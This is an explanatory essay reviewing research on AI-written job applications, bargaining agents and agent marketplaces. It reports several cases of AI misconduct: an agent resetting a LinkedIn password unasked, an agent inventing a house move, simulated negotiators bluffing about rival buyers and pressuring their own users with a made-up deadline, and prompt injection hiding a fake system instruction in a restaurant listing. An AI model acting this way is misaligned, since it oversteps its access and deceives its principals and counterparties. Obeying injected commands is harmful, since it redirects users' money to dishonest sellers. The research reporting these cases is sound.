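The economist Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how a costly signal can reveal someone's ability even if it produces nothing useful. The reward for sending it must be more than it costs able people but less than it costs others. Suppose the better prospects from a tailored letter are worth $3 to an applicant. A strong programmer sees at once what the job involves and writes the letter with $1 worth of effort. A weak one would need $5 worth of effort, so he sends a standard letter. The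 employer can then infer ability from the letter, even though either programmer could have written it.

Some weak applicants write tailored letters and some strong ones don't. Suppose half the applicants are strong, and 80% of the strong and 20% of the weak send a tailored letter. Out of 100 applicants, 40 strong ones and 10 weak ones send one, so an applicant who sends one has an 80% chance of being strong. If AI makes tailoring nearly effortless and 80% of both groups do it, the employer receives 40 tailored letters from each group. The chance falls to 50%, the same as if the employer had read no letters. A strong applicant who still writes her own letter is also worse off, because hers looks like all the others.

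### What employers paid for a tailored letter

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested this on Freelancer.com, a website where employers post one-off jobs and freelancers reply with a short written proposal and a price. Galdin says in the Tuck School of Business's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that employers on the site receive around 60 applications within a few minutes. The company shared its records of about 61,000 small coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. ChatGPT was released midway through this period, and in April 2023 the website gave paying members a button that wrote a proposal for them.

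To measure tailoring, the researchers had a language model answer nine questions about each proposal and score each answer 0, 1 or 2. Five questions were about the particular job, such as whether the freelancer had read the details and understood how hard the task was. The other four covered skills, experience, clear English and a professional tone. The questions about the job counted double, but a proposal scored zero on them if it was almost a copy of another by the same freelancer. The total ran from 0 to 18 and averaged 5.2 before ChatGPT, 7.5 in the last four months of the data, and 11.9 for proposals from those months where the freelancer used the button.

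Before ChatGPT, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a freelancer's chances as much as cutting the price by $25.67. By the last four months, the figure had fallen to $14.85. According to the paper's summary, employers were willing to pay a lot for tailoring before language models "but not after". That overstates the drop, since tailoring kept more than half its value by this measure.

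At first, employers had good reason to care about tailoring, because freelancers who spent longer on a proposal tailored it more and were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. They spent only about a minute and a half on average. Later, tailoring no longer predicted five-star work, and among proposals written with the button, the more tailored ones had taken less time.

### Who would get the jobs without letters?

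The website doesn't record freelancers' ability, so these comparisons can't show whether employers hired weaker people. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a structural model, a set of equations describing how freelancers and employers decide, and fitted it to the data from before ChatGPT. Each freelancer has an ability a and a cost c, the least she would accept for the job. She chooses a price b and spends e minutes on the proposal. The employer sees the price, the proposal and her profile, but not her effort or ability.

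The model infers ability from effort. A freelancer should keep working on a proposal until one more minute costs her as much as it brings in, which is when

e ÷ exp(a) = (rise in her chance of getting the job per extra minute) × (b − c)

The left side is the cost of another minute, which rises with the time she has already spent and falls with her ability. The researchers use the records to estimate how the chance of getting a job varies with price and effort. They then infer c from the price she chose and solve for a. Suppose two freelancers would each gain $60 from a job, and another minute would raise either one's chance of getting it by a tenth of a percentage point, so that minute is worth 6 cents to each. If one stops after a minute and the other after two, exp(a) is twice as large for the second in the model.

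Galdin and Silbert then simulated the same market without informative letters, so that employers had to choose by price and by visible characteristics such as reputation and country. Employers hired the ablest fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The change also depended on freelancers' costs:

| Change in the chance of getting a job | Lowest-cost fifth | Highest-cost fifth |
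|---|---|---|
| Ablest fifth | −14.9% | −24.1% |
| Least able fifth | +13.8% | +38.6% |

Able freelancers tended to have higher costs, so many could not make up for the lost signal by cutting their prices. Their profiles did not help much either, because visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. Wages fell by 5% on average. Employers gained very slightly, because the lower prices more than offset the weaker work.

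The 19% figure comes from a simulation that assumes freelancers choose their prices and effort optimally and employers don't treat a high price as a sign of quality. The model also leaves out the future, which leads to the odd conclusion that more than a quarter of freelancers would pay to be hired. They probably want a first good review. "Ability" here means whatever makes it easier to put effort into proposals, so a brilliant programmer who hates writing them would count as a weak one. The simulation also makes letters worthless and gives employers no new way to choose. Letters kept some value in the real market, so the actual change was probably smaller.

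In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) used 5.8 million applications from 2023 to study how employers on the same website responded to the button. The link between tailoring a proposal and getting a callback (a private chat that the employer starts) fell by 52%. It fell by 36% even for proposals written without the button, so employers seem to have discounted everyone's proposals. Employers who had hired recently discounted them most. Employers also gave 22% more weight to reputation when deciding whom to contact.

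Cui and colleagues found no change in prices or in the share of jobs that employers filled or freelancers completed. This is somewhat reassuring, but the jobs could still have gone to different people, and the data end five months after the button's launch.

### Did letters favour the right people?

Employers who judge applicants by their letters may reward fluent writing more than ability, in which case losing the letter as a signal would do less harm and might even help. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) provides the best evidence for this. In a 2021 experiment, 480,948 people were joining an online job market, and a random half of them received software that suggested corrections to their spelling, grammar and style. Those with the software were 8% more likely to get hired. Employers rated both groups at about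 8.84 out of ten, though they should have rated the group with the software lower if good writing had been a signal of ability.

van Inwegen and colleagues conclude that better writing mainly helps employers understand what an applicant can do. They call this the "clarity view", as opposed to the "signaling view". The two views can both be right, because the software corrected a profile that its owner had written and would use for many applications. It did not produce evidence that someone had read a particular job description. On Freelancer.com, too, employers paid for tailoring to the job, while the score for skills, experience, English and tone made no detectable difference. That counts against the idea that letters there mostly rewarded fluent English.

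AI can hide or reveal people's ability, depending on whether it helps experts or non-experts more. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) had 343 people write pitches for jobs or business ideas, in a field they had worked in and in one they hadn't. They wrote each pitch alone and could then improve it with ChatGPT. Experienced evaluators, who knew which pitches had involved ChatGPT, guessed whether each writer was an expert. ChatGPT increased the evaluators' errors by 4–9% on average because it made experts and non-experts sound more alike.

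However, it made guesses about writers from non-English-speaking countries more accurate. To see how this can happen, suppose that in the earlier example only 40% of strong applicants and 20% of weak ones can write a convincing letter in English. An applicant with a convincing letter then has a 67% chance of being strong. If AI raises these rates to 80% and 30%, the chance rises to 73%. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that experts with limited English knew enough of their industry's vocabulary to get good results from ChatGPT, while non-experts did not. But they ran the experiment in 2023, and current models can supply the vocabulary, so experts may have lost this advantage.

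### When an agent sends the applications

The Freelancer.com button was a writing tool, not an AI agent, because a person still had to choose each job and click the button. Agents can now do those steps too. LoopCV says its *AI Job Application Agent* finds jobs, adapts the user's CV, writes the letters and applies "while you sleep". Daniel Chait, who runs the recruitment software company Greenhouse, told Fortune (2026) that people can buy a tool for about $20 that applies to every job on his platform.

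*Claude Haiku Reset My LinkedIn Password Mid-Application* (2026) retells a Reddit user's account of an agent that sent 1,000 applications in two days. When the agent was logged out of LinkedIn, it reset the password without asking. It also emailed a CV to a company that had no application form. The user reported getting interviews, but we can't judge how well such agents work from one person's story.

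Unlike writing tools, agents also make the decision to apply less informative. If someone has time to apply for only 20 of 1,000 openings, each of those 20 employers learns that she prefers its job to most others. If her agent applies for all 1,000, the employers learn nothing about her preferences. The agent may describe her qualifications accurately but still say she was excited to read about a company she has never heard of.

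Recruiters now process about 291 applications per hire, up from about 100 in early 2021 (Walker, 2026, *The job application got faster. The job search got worse*). Nobody seems to know how many of these come from agents, since one-click application forms also make applying easier. On Freelancer.com, the average number of applications per coding job rose from 29 to 63 after ChatGPT's release, even though the site limits how many each freelancer can send (six a month for free members in 2023). Like GitHub's cap on pull requests, such limits make applications scarce again, which restores some of their value as a sign of interest.

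Many employers have responded by automating their screening. Some use filters that match keywords or score CVs, and about 63% of American applicants have had an interview with an AI system. In a survey that Walker cites, only 21% of recruiters were "very confident" that their systems did not reject qualified people. *The Algorithmic Barrier* (2026) argues that rigid filters make hiring harder because they reject people who meet the requirements before anyone has read their applications. The paper is conceptual and does not measure how often this happens. Keyword filters are also a poor defence against agents, which can copy the keywords from the advertisement into every CV.

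The evidence for AI interviews is better. Poets & Quants' *AI Did The Job Interview. The Results Shocked Everyone* covers a randomised study by the economist Brian Jabarian. AI interviewers increased job offers by 12%, job starts by 18%, and the number of people still in the job a month later by 17%. But 38% of the applicants in Walker's figures said they had abandoned an application because it included an AI interview.

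Applicants and employers also trust each other less, though AI is only part of the cause. Greenhouse estimates that 18–22% of advertised jobs are "ghost jobs" that companies are not actively trying to fill, which they can post without AI. *Applicants 'ghosted' as AI floods job market* (Edmunds, 2026) describes a survey in which 44% of workers said that an employer had stopped replying to them, and a quarter of hiring managers said the same of a candidate they had chosen. *Neither side thinks hiring is working* (Cawley, 2026) reports that some young applicants now rewrite their CVs for fear of sounding like AI. This takes time and is unlikely to help employers, because an agent can imitate a plainer style too.

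### What replaces the letter, and who loses

Freelancer.com kept its written proposals while employers paid less attention to them, so this is drift rather than displacement. Employers have to get the information some other way, and they will probably have to do more of the work themselves. Before ChatGPT, the 29 applicants for a typical coding job spent a total of about 43 minutes on their proposals. An employer who gave 291 applicants a 20-minute live interview each would need 97 hours to make one hire. Live interviews are harder to fake than letters, but they can replace letters only if the employer has another way to shorten the list first.

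When written proposals stop being informative, employers on a website that already collects ratings can most easily rely on those instead, which hurts newcomers most. In Galdin and Silbert's estimates from before ChatGPT, employers valued a freelancer with a high reputation about $87 more than one nobody had hired yet, on jobs where the typical bid was $140. A tailored proposal was one of the few ways a newcomer could narrow that gap. Without it, she may have to work for very little until she has some reviews. In the simulation, hiring shifted much less between nationality groups than between able and weak freelancers within them, even though employers preferred Europeans to South Asians by about $75, other things being equal.

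Where ratings don't exist, employers may rely more on credentials. Spence's own example of a signal was education, which in his model can reveal ability without making anyone more productive. If employers demand a degree because they can no longer trust a letter, applicants will spend years proving the ability that a letter used to suggest, and those who can't afford the degree will lose out. Referrals take much less time and money but, like vouching in open-source projects, they favour people who already know someone.

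Tests could be fairer because they measure the work itself. A programmer with no degree and no contacts can still repair a faulty program. But an AI agent can often repair it too, so the employer has to supervise the test or ask the applicant to explain the solution live. Both are harder for people who live far away, care for children or can't take time off from their present job. In the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues, evaluators wanted more checks that take extra work when writers had used ChatGPT, with demand for a background check or market research rising by 6–9%.

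Employers might also give up on telling applicants apart and choose the cheapest. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) found a shift in this direction on Upwork, another freelance website. After ChatGPT's release, clients in the job categories most exposed to AI gave less weight to workers' profiles and more to price. Clients may have stopped trusting the profiles, or they may have decided that whom they hired mattered less because AI was doing more of the work. On Freelancer.com, by contrast, employers' sensitivity to price hardly changed.

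Galdin and Silbert suggest hiring people for a short trial so that employers can judge their work directly. This is practical for a coding job that takes an afternoon. For a permanent post, it mostly suits people who are out of work or can risk leaving a secure job for one that may end in a month.

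## Agents that bargain on people's behalf

An agent that applies for jobs can only ask and leave the decision to the employer, but other agents negotiate, sometimes with each other. Bargaining seems one of the safer activities to delegate because it is open strategic action, and Ben's £70 for the fence is still an opening bid if his agent makes it. But the agent may get better or worse terms than Ben would have got himself, and he and Ana may lose something else if they stop haggling in person.

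### A market without hagglers

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in December 2025 in which AI agents did all the bargaining for 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco. Beforehand, the company's model Claude interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. The answers became the agent's instructions. Each participant had a $100 budget. Anthropic paid this out afterwards as a gift card, plus what they had earned and minus what they had spent, so a bad deal cost them money.

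The agents met on Slack, the company's messaging system. A program picked agents at random to take turns, and on its turn an agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. Once trading began, the owners could not approve deals or advise their agents, though Anthropic says agents shouldn't work this way outside an experiment. The agents listed more than 500 items and struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees then met and handed over the goods. One employee received a snowboard identical to one he already owned, and his agent would have avoided this if it had asked him a single question.

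Anthropic also ran a second experiment without telling the participants. It ran four copies of the market in parallel, with the same people, goods and instructions. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting an agent that used Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. Because the assignment was random, people with better goods or shrewder instructions were no more likely to get the stronger model. Only one of the four markets, an all-Opus one, was real, and participants did not learn which until they had completed a survey.

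### What a stronger agent was worth

| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals per participant | About 2 more |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher (not statistically significant) |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Owner's satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.2 points higher (not statistically significant) |

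In the most striking example, the same person sold a broken folding bicycle to the same buyer in two of the markets, for $65 with an Opus agent and for $38 with a Haiku agent. Most gaps were much smaller, but the average item cost only about $20, so a seller with the weaker agent still lost about 13% of the price.

Participants made between five and six deals per market on average. At that rate, being represented by Haiku instead of Opus would cost someone about $14 in worse prices, and missing two deals would also be a large loss. However, the price estimates come only from completed deals. Anthropic points out that they may overstate Opus's skill at haggling if it was also better at finding promising trades.

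Better agents do not seem to have produced more trade overall. The real market, where every agent was Opus, had 186 deals, while the other three markets averaged about 199. This comparison is rough, since one of those three was also all-Opus, but it suggests that Opus agents in the mixed markets won many of their extra deals at the expense of people represented by Haiku. A higher price for the seller is always a loss to the buyer, so much of the better model's advantage would disappear if everyone had it.

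The participants hardly seemed to notice any of this. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05, while deals by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. The survey showed them their results from all four markets, which gave them an unusually good chance to notice. An ordinary customer would see only the $38 and not know that $65 had been possible.

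Still, the evidence that people cannot tell the difference is weaker than the evidence that they lost money. Of the 28 respondents in the mixed markets who had Opus once and Haiku once, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. With so few people, the true share who would prefer Opus could be from about 40% to nearly 80%. Some participants may also have noticed the lower price and not minded, since someone who wants to get rid of a broken bicycle may not care much what it sells for.

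The stakes were also small, and the traders were colleagues who had volunteered and liked the idea of letting an AI trade for them. Anthropic was testing its own product and may welcome evidence that its better models get better deals, though it has less reason to advertise that customers can't tell the difference. People negotiating over a flat or a salary would probably look up comparable prices, so they would be more likely to notice a bad deal, but a bad deal would also cost them far more.

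### Do instructions matter?

Some participants told Claude to negotiate aggressively, including one who asked it to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". This made no significant difference to whether their items sold or to what they paid as buyers. Sellers who gave these instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After accounting for asking prices, Anthropic found no significant effect of aggressive instructions.

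That adjustment may remove part of the effect of hard haggling, because naming a high price is one of the main ways to haggle hard. A safer conclusion is that a tough manner had little effect beyond that of a high asking price. Anthropic also didn't assign the instructions at random, so people who asked their agents to be aggressive may have differed in other ways from those who didn't.

*Agentic Interactions* (2026), a paper by Alex Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra that first circulated in 2025, puts much more emphasis on the person behind the agent. They had people write their own instructions for agents that bought and sold on their behalf, and compared the results with bargaining between humans in the same setting. Results varied at least as much between agents as between humans, even though agents might be expected to even out the differences between people, since a shy person's agent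 need not be shy.

Imas and colleagues found that the gender and personality of the people who wrote the instructions explained much of the difference in how well their agents did, although the agents were told nothing about them. Some of these patterns were the reverse of those seen when people bargain for themselves, so the people who gain from delegating may not be the ones who were good at haggling. The paper calls the skill of getting an agent to pursue what one wants "machine fluency". According to notes on a talk about *Agentic Interactions*, the participants bargained over cars, and poor prompts tended to set strict limits, such as a minimum price, while good ones gave rich instructions.

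The disagreement with Project Deal may come from how the agents got their instructions. Anthropic had Claude interview everyone and turn the answers into instructions, which probably evened out differences in people's ability to write them. Its employees are presumably also more fluent with AI than most people. If the interviews explain the disagreement, a good interview could protect people who write poor prompts. However, an agent can learn only a limited amount about its owner in a short conversation. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel in which employees' agents traded books, agents that had chatted with their owners for about five minutes ranked pairs of books as their owners did 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. There, too, the choice of model affected negotiations more than the instructions did.

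Some instructions do matter a great deal. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between AI agents over supply contracts that lost value the longer a deal took. The level of patience specified in each agent's instructions explained 90% of the variation that the experimental design produced in how the two sides divided the gains. A firm can set its agent's patience for free, and the setting need not match how much delay costs the firm.

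Liang and Xu also found that a more capable model does not always get better terms. It usually got them against a weaker model from the same company, as in Project Deal. But Alibaba's strongest Qwen model, though highly capable, kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to other companies' models. So which agent is best may depend on which model is on the other side and on whether one is buying or selling.

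### What haggling does besides setting a price

One participant in Project Deal reminded Claude that he would be trading with coworkers and said he wanted them to think of him as "nice and not a haggler". He also hoped to help them take up new hobbies. He probably cared more about these goals than about the price.

People who haggle face to face can show this kind of goodwill. Suppose a seller could get $65 for his bicycle but sells it to a colleague for $38. Giving up $27 is a costly signal that he values being on good terms with her, and she may trust him more readily the next time one of them has to act first. But if his agent accepts $38, she can't tell whether he asked it to be generous or had the weaker model, so he may get no credit for the $27 he gave up.

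People also learn how honest others are by haggling with them. If Ana notices that Ben exaggerates when they bargain over a ladder, she will check what he says about the fence. But she learns more about the agent than about Ben if the agent is the one exaggerating. People can still meet through the exchange, as the employees did when they handed over their goods, but they know less about each other than if they had bargained themselves.

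Some of what people learn from their agents' exchanges may also be false. In Project Deal, one employee's agent offered a free day with her dog. An interested agent apologised for a slow reply, explaining that "life got busy with moving into my new place". It had invented the move. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a human chatting online. Unlike the Zurich accounts on Reddit, which invented lives to win arguments, this agent had nothing obvious to gain. The outing went ahead and no harm came of it, but the dog's owner could easily have believed that her colleague had just moved.

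Laboratory experiments also suggest that people care about more than the total gain when they bargain. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), groups of three traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. If a blue chip is worth 20 cents to one player and 90 cents to another, a trade can make both better off. In one version of the game, groups of humans achieved 59% of the greatest possible gain and groups of agents based on GPT-4o achieved 62%. But the humans proposed trades that looked fair, such as one chip for one chip, while the agents made more generous offers that other agents usually accepted.

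*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, interprets the even swaps as a way to show trustworthiness and build lasting relationships, so people who trade this way may be giving up money for something useful. This is plausible for neighbours or business partners, but the players in these games were strangers, and the follow-up identified them only by names such as Bear and Bird. Perhaps they brought the habit from ordinary life. Neither study measured whether relationships suffer when agents don't make even swaps.

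### Adviser, coach or delegate?

People can use AI in a negotiation without handing it over. Zhu and colleagues had 243 people, in groups of three, play the chip game three times, each time with a different kind of help from the same model:

- **Adviser:** the AI recommended a move, which the player could accept, change or ignore.
- **Coach:** the player drafted a move, and the AI commented on it.
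- **Delegate:** the AI made the move, and the player could not veto it.

Players decided on each turn whether to use the help, and the other players could not see whether they had used it. When asked which kind they would choose for another game, 44% picked the adviser, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while 21% wanted none. One player who liked the adviser said, "I still have full control".

Yet groups seemed to do best with the delegate, achieving about 62% of the greatest possible gain, compared with 54% for groups without AI. The adviser and the coach made no detectable difference. The result for the delegate is uncertain because it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the groups without AI came from an earlier experiment.

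Zhu and colleagues attribute the gap to a "human filter". Players changed 29% of the offers they got from the adviser, more often making them smaller than larger, and only 31% revised an offer after hearing from the coach. But the figures only partly fit this explanation. Accepted offers that involved AI created almost as much value with the adviser (3.20) as with the delegate (3.29). Offers that players made without help differed more, creating 2.68 in adviser games and 3.11 in delegate games. Players may have copied the better offers they saw delegates make, or the stronger bargainers may have preferred to play for themselves in delegate games. The AI also took about ten seconds of a sixty-second turn to answer, which left players less time to think about its advice.

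The delegates do not seem to have exploited people who bargained for themselves. In delegate games, players who never used the AI for an offer gained slightly more than those who did. This may again reflect which players chose not to use it, but it is some evidence that an agent can benefit its principal without harming others.

People who prefer to keep control could compromise by using an agent that checks with them as it negotiates. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, tested this in 11,200 simulated negotiations, with a language model playing the user. Agents whose users took part earned 13.7% more on average than agents that only had written instructions. A conversation before the negotiation produced about half of this gain.

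However, the agents' misconduct towards the other side roughly doubled when a user was present. For example, an agent might threaten to go to other buyers when there were none, or misstate how far an offer had moved. Agents also misled or pressured their own users in 14.3% of games, in one case by inventing a two-minute deadline. This behaviour did not earn them more money, and it continued when the user said only things like "I'll leave it to you". Having a person approve each deal is therefore a weak safeguard if that person sees only what the agent reports. In these simulations, users never saw the messages between the agents.

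### The price of an AI label

People who believe they are facing an AI offer less in bargaining, just as they argued back less in Tomaino's debates. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, studied this with 2,234 Americans in groups of three. In each of ten rounds, a group had up to two minutes to divide 12 points, which lost value as time passed. Any two players could agree on a division and leave the third with nothing, or all three could agree. One randomly chosen round counted for real money.

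The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", but every player was human. Players did not know their own label, so it could not have changed how they played. Any consistent difference had to come from how the others treated them. In groups with both labels, the results were:

| | Labelled "Human" | Labelled "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Included in the final agreement | 88.2% of rounds | 83.5% of rounds |
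| Average payoff when included | £0.996 | £0.873 |
| Average payoff over all rounds | £0.879 | £0.725 |

The players labelled "AI" earned about 18% less, mostly because they got worse terms. If others had included them as often as the "Humans" (88.2% of the time) but they had still averaged 87.3p when included, they would have earned about 77p on average, closing only about 4p of the 15p gap. They earned less even when all three players agreed to the deal, so checking whether everyone had consented would not have revealed the problem.

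The disadvantage began with the opening offers. Players labelled "Human" who had one opponent of each kind offered the "Human" about 3.3 points and the "AI" about 2.4. Players labelled "AI" made much the same distinction, since they did not know that others saw them that way. The gap in earnings did not clearly shrink over the ten rounds, although players had the same partners throughout and could see how they behaved.

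The gap in earnings between players labelled "Human" and "AI" depended on the make-up of the group. It was 22p per round with two "Humans" and one "AI", but 12p with one "Human" and two "AIs". Groups in which everyone had the same label earned similar amounts, at 80.5p per player when all were "Human" and 76.8p when all were "AI". So the "AI" label cost people most when they were the only one in the group who had it, as early users of bargaining agents would often be.

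People might offer an AI less because they don't think it deserves a fair share, or because they expect it to accept a low offer. To help separate these explanations, Godazgar and colleagues told some groups that the "AIs" acted independently and others that they played on behalf of people. If players were stingy only because no person would lose, the second description should have narrowed the gap in offers. The gap was only slightly smaller, at 14.8p instead of 16.0p, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest effect. The attention check also covered only the labels, so some players may have forgotten that an "AI" was playing for a person.

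A real agent might overcome part of this disadvantage. The game allowed no conversation, so players could not explain an offer or plead for a better one, both of which language models do well. A real agent can also hold out longer than a person in a hurry. But between two equally skilled negotiators, the one seen as an AI seems to be worse off.

### Disclosure and unequal access

These results create a problem for rules that would make agents identify themselves. If disclosure costs the person an agent represents about 18%, people have a reason to hide their agents, and those who are honest lose out to those who aren't. This may hurt people who depend on an agent most, such as someone who can't negotiate in the local language. A rule that everyone follows would be fairer than a voluntary one, but people who use agents would still be at a disadvantage when dealing with people who bargain for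 themselves.

Concealing that a bargainer is an AI agent does less harm than concealing it in a debate, because an offer of $55 for a bicycle is worth $55 whoever makes it. Claims made while bargaining, such as "I have another buyer" or "I've just moved house", can still be deceptive. A rule against inventing such facts would address this directly, and it would apply equally to people.

Where disclosure is useful, it should probably cover whose interests the agent serves. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, warn of "shadow principals", the developers, platforms and advertisers whose aims an agent may pursue alongside its user's. Someone who buys a car through an AI agent that is free to use has more reason to worry that the dealer's advertising pays for the agent than that the dealer might recognise the agent as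 a machine.

Unequal access to good agents is a separate problem. People already differ in how well they haggle, and an agent could help someone who hates haggling or doesn't know what things cost. Its results should be compared with how that person would have done alone, which Project Deal did not test. Even the Haiku users may have done better than they would have alone, or sold things they would otherwise never have listed. But bad hagglers usually know they are bad at it and can ask a friend to help. If people cannot tell that their agent is weak, they have no reason to replace it, and companies have less reason to improve the cheap ones.

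Users therefore need something to compare their results with. As Anthropic's design suggests, a service could replay a sample of past negotiations with a different model and tell users how much better or worse they would have done. Contracts that lose money are easier to catch, because a simple check before signing would prevent them. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, the least capable models agreed to contracts that lost money for one side 19.2% of the time, compared with 0.6% for mid-range models and 0% for the strongest. This check would not help the person who sold a bicycle for $38, because that sale still made a profit.

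Giving everyone a better agent would reduce the inequality but might leave the group no better off. A single agent that serves all sides could avoid competition between agents. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) simulated four everyday tasks, such as placing a group food order, and found that groups did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everyone. This may not hold when a buyer wants a low price and a seller wants a high one, since friends ordering dinner mostly want the same thing. The buyer and seller would each have to trust the shared agent not to favour the other.

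Fixed prices have long been a simpler remedy for ordinary purchases. Customers don't have to haggle, and poor negotiators pay the same as good ones. Fixed prices would protect people with weak agents just as well, as long as shops show every agent the same price.

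## Marketplaces where agents buy and sell

A fixed price saves people from haggling, but they still have to find a seller, check the goods, arrange payment and complain if something goes wrong. Economists call the cost of this effort transaction costs. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, argue that AI agents could reduce these costs so much that people would make many deals that are now too much trouble. The title refers to Ronald Coase, the economist who argued in 1937 that transaction costs help to determine how people organise business.

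### Deals that are too much trouble

Suppose Ana would lend out her pressure washer for an afternoon for £5, and a stranger across town would pay £15 to borrow one. The deal would make them £10 better off together. But if each has to spend half an hour messaging, and values that time at £8, the deal costs £16 to arrange, so it doesn't happen. If agents cut the work to a couple of minutes each, arranging the deal costs about £1, so it goes ahead.

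Agents can also bargain with many sellers at once and keep negotiating for months. Shahidi and colleagues imagine an agent that starts negotiating in January 2026 for a summer 2027 rental. Another of their examples is a job applicant who may not ask about maternity leave because the employer could guess why she wants to know. If every applicant's agent asked every permitted question and passed on only the relevant answers, the question would reveal nothing about her.

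Messages that take little effort to send burden the people who receive them, as employers have found with job applications. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond by charging for messages or limiting them. They also warn that shops could charge buyers more once the buyers' agents reveal how much they want something. The internet mostly failed to even out prices, though many economists had predicted that it would by making prices easy to compare. The paper therefore leaves open whether agents will benefit people overall.

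Some errands are also worth doing for their own sake. In slides for a talk on the paper, Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025) mention an essay by the novelist Kurt Vonnegut about how he enjoyed going out to buy envelopes, an errand an agent could have done for him.

### A simulated market

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft researchers built to see how well AI agents buy and sell when agents represent both customers and businesses. One version had Mexican restaurants and the other had building contractors. The larger markets had 100 fictional customers and 300 fictional businesses.

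Each customer's agent receives a request, such as a plate of crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. It searches for restaurants, writes to some of them, and pays for one of the offers it gets back. The restaurants' agents know their own menus and prices but not the customer's budget. The researchers score each purchase as

value × fit − price

where the value is twice the average price of the items the customer wants. Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. Suppose flautas cost $11 on average, so that the right meal is worth $22 to the customer. If the agent buys it for $10, the score is 12. If the restaurant has no live music, the score is −10, as though the customer had thrown the meal away. Real customers are usually more forgiving. The total of these scores is called consumer welfare.

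When the researchers gave each agent the three businesses that best matched its request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible total. Agents that had to find businesses through an ordinary keyword search did worse, but the leading models still did better than a shopper would by choosing the cheapest suitable menu without checking for things like live music.

Longer lists of search results made the agents' choices worse. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, consumer welfare fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this did not improve its results.

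This is a problem for the transaction-cost argument, which depends on agents making good use of far more options than a person has time to consider. Bansal and colleagues suspect that when an agent talks to many unsuitable businesses, it has more text to keep track of and is more likely to receive a poor offer first.

### Why a fast seller beats a good one

Every model in the experiments strongly favoured the first offer it received, accepting it 60–100% of the time and hardly ever choosing the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times, but when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, it chose the first offer only 4.5 times as often as the third (60% against 13.3%). These percentages could come from as few as 15 purchases, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

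Accepting the first offer isn't always a mistake. A related test of whether agents prefer businesses at the top of a search list used three identical businesses. If the businesses in this test were also identical, the agents lost nothing by not waiting. But an agent that pays before seeing the other offers can't know whether they are better.

A bias like this encourages sellers to compete on speed. Suppose three restaurants each make $4 on an order, and agents accept the first offer 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A restaurant whose offer moves from second to first earns an extra $2.80 per customer on average (70% of $4). Better food or a lower price would raise its earnings much less, because most agents pay before comparing offers. Restaurants would spend on faster software, and a good restaurant with slow software would lose customers to a worse one with faster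 software.

A marketplace operator could prevent this by holding all offers for a minute and delivering them together in random order. The leading models showed little preference for businesses at the top of the search results, so they might compare offers fairly if they saw them all at once. Economists have proposed a similar delay for stock exchanges, where traders also spend heavily on speed.

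### Fake awards and hidden commands

Bansal and colleagues also had some businesses try to manipulate the agents. Some claimed awards they had not won, invented happy customers, or warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others used prompt injection, which means hiding commands to the AI in ordinary text. For example, one restaurant's description included a fake system instruction to always choose it.

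Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these manipulation attempts. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, although strong prompt injection had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o and two smaller models with downloadable weights were easy to manipulate, and prompt injection often redirected all their payments to the dishonest business. Fake awards and invented customers also worked on the smaller models.

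Claiming a fake award for a restaurant is a familiar kind of concealed strategic action. Prompt injection is different because it tries to take control of the customer's agent rather than give it a reason to prefer the restaurant. The customer might never find out about either.

These results come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so newer agents may be more patient and harder to fool, but they still often fail at the basic task. In autumn 2026 the payment company Visa had 22 AI agents shop for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that only 57% of the shopping trips ended with a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misunderstood what the customer wanted or failed to ask an obvious question, such as whether the television had to work for gaming.

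Models newer than those from 2025 therefore still have difficulty finding the right product. The Visa test did not measure whether agents still rush to accept the first offer or believe fake awards.

### High prices without an agreement

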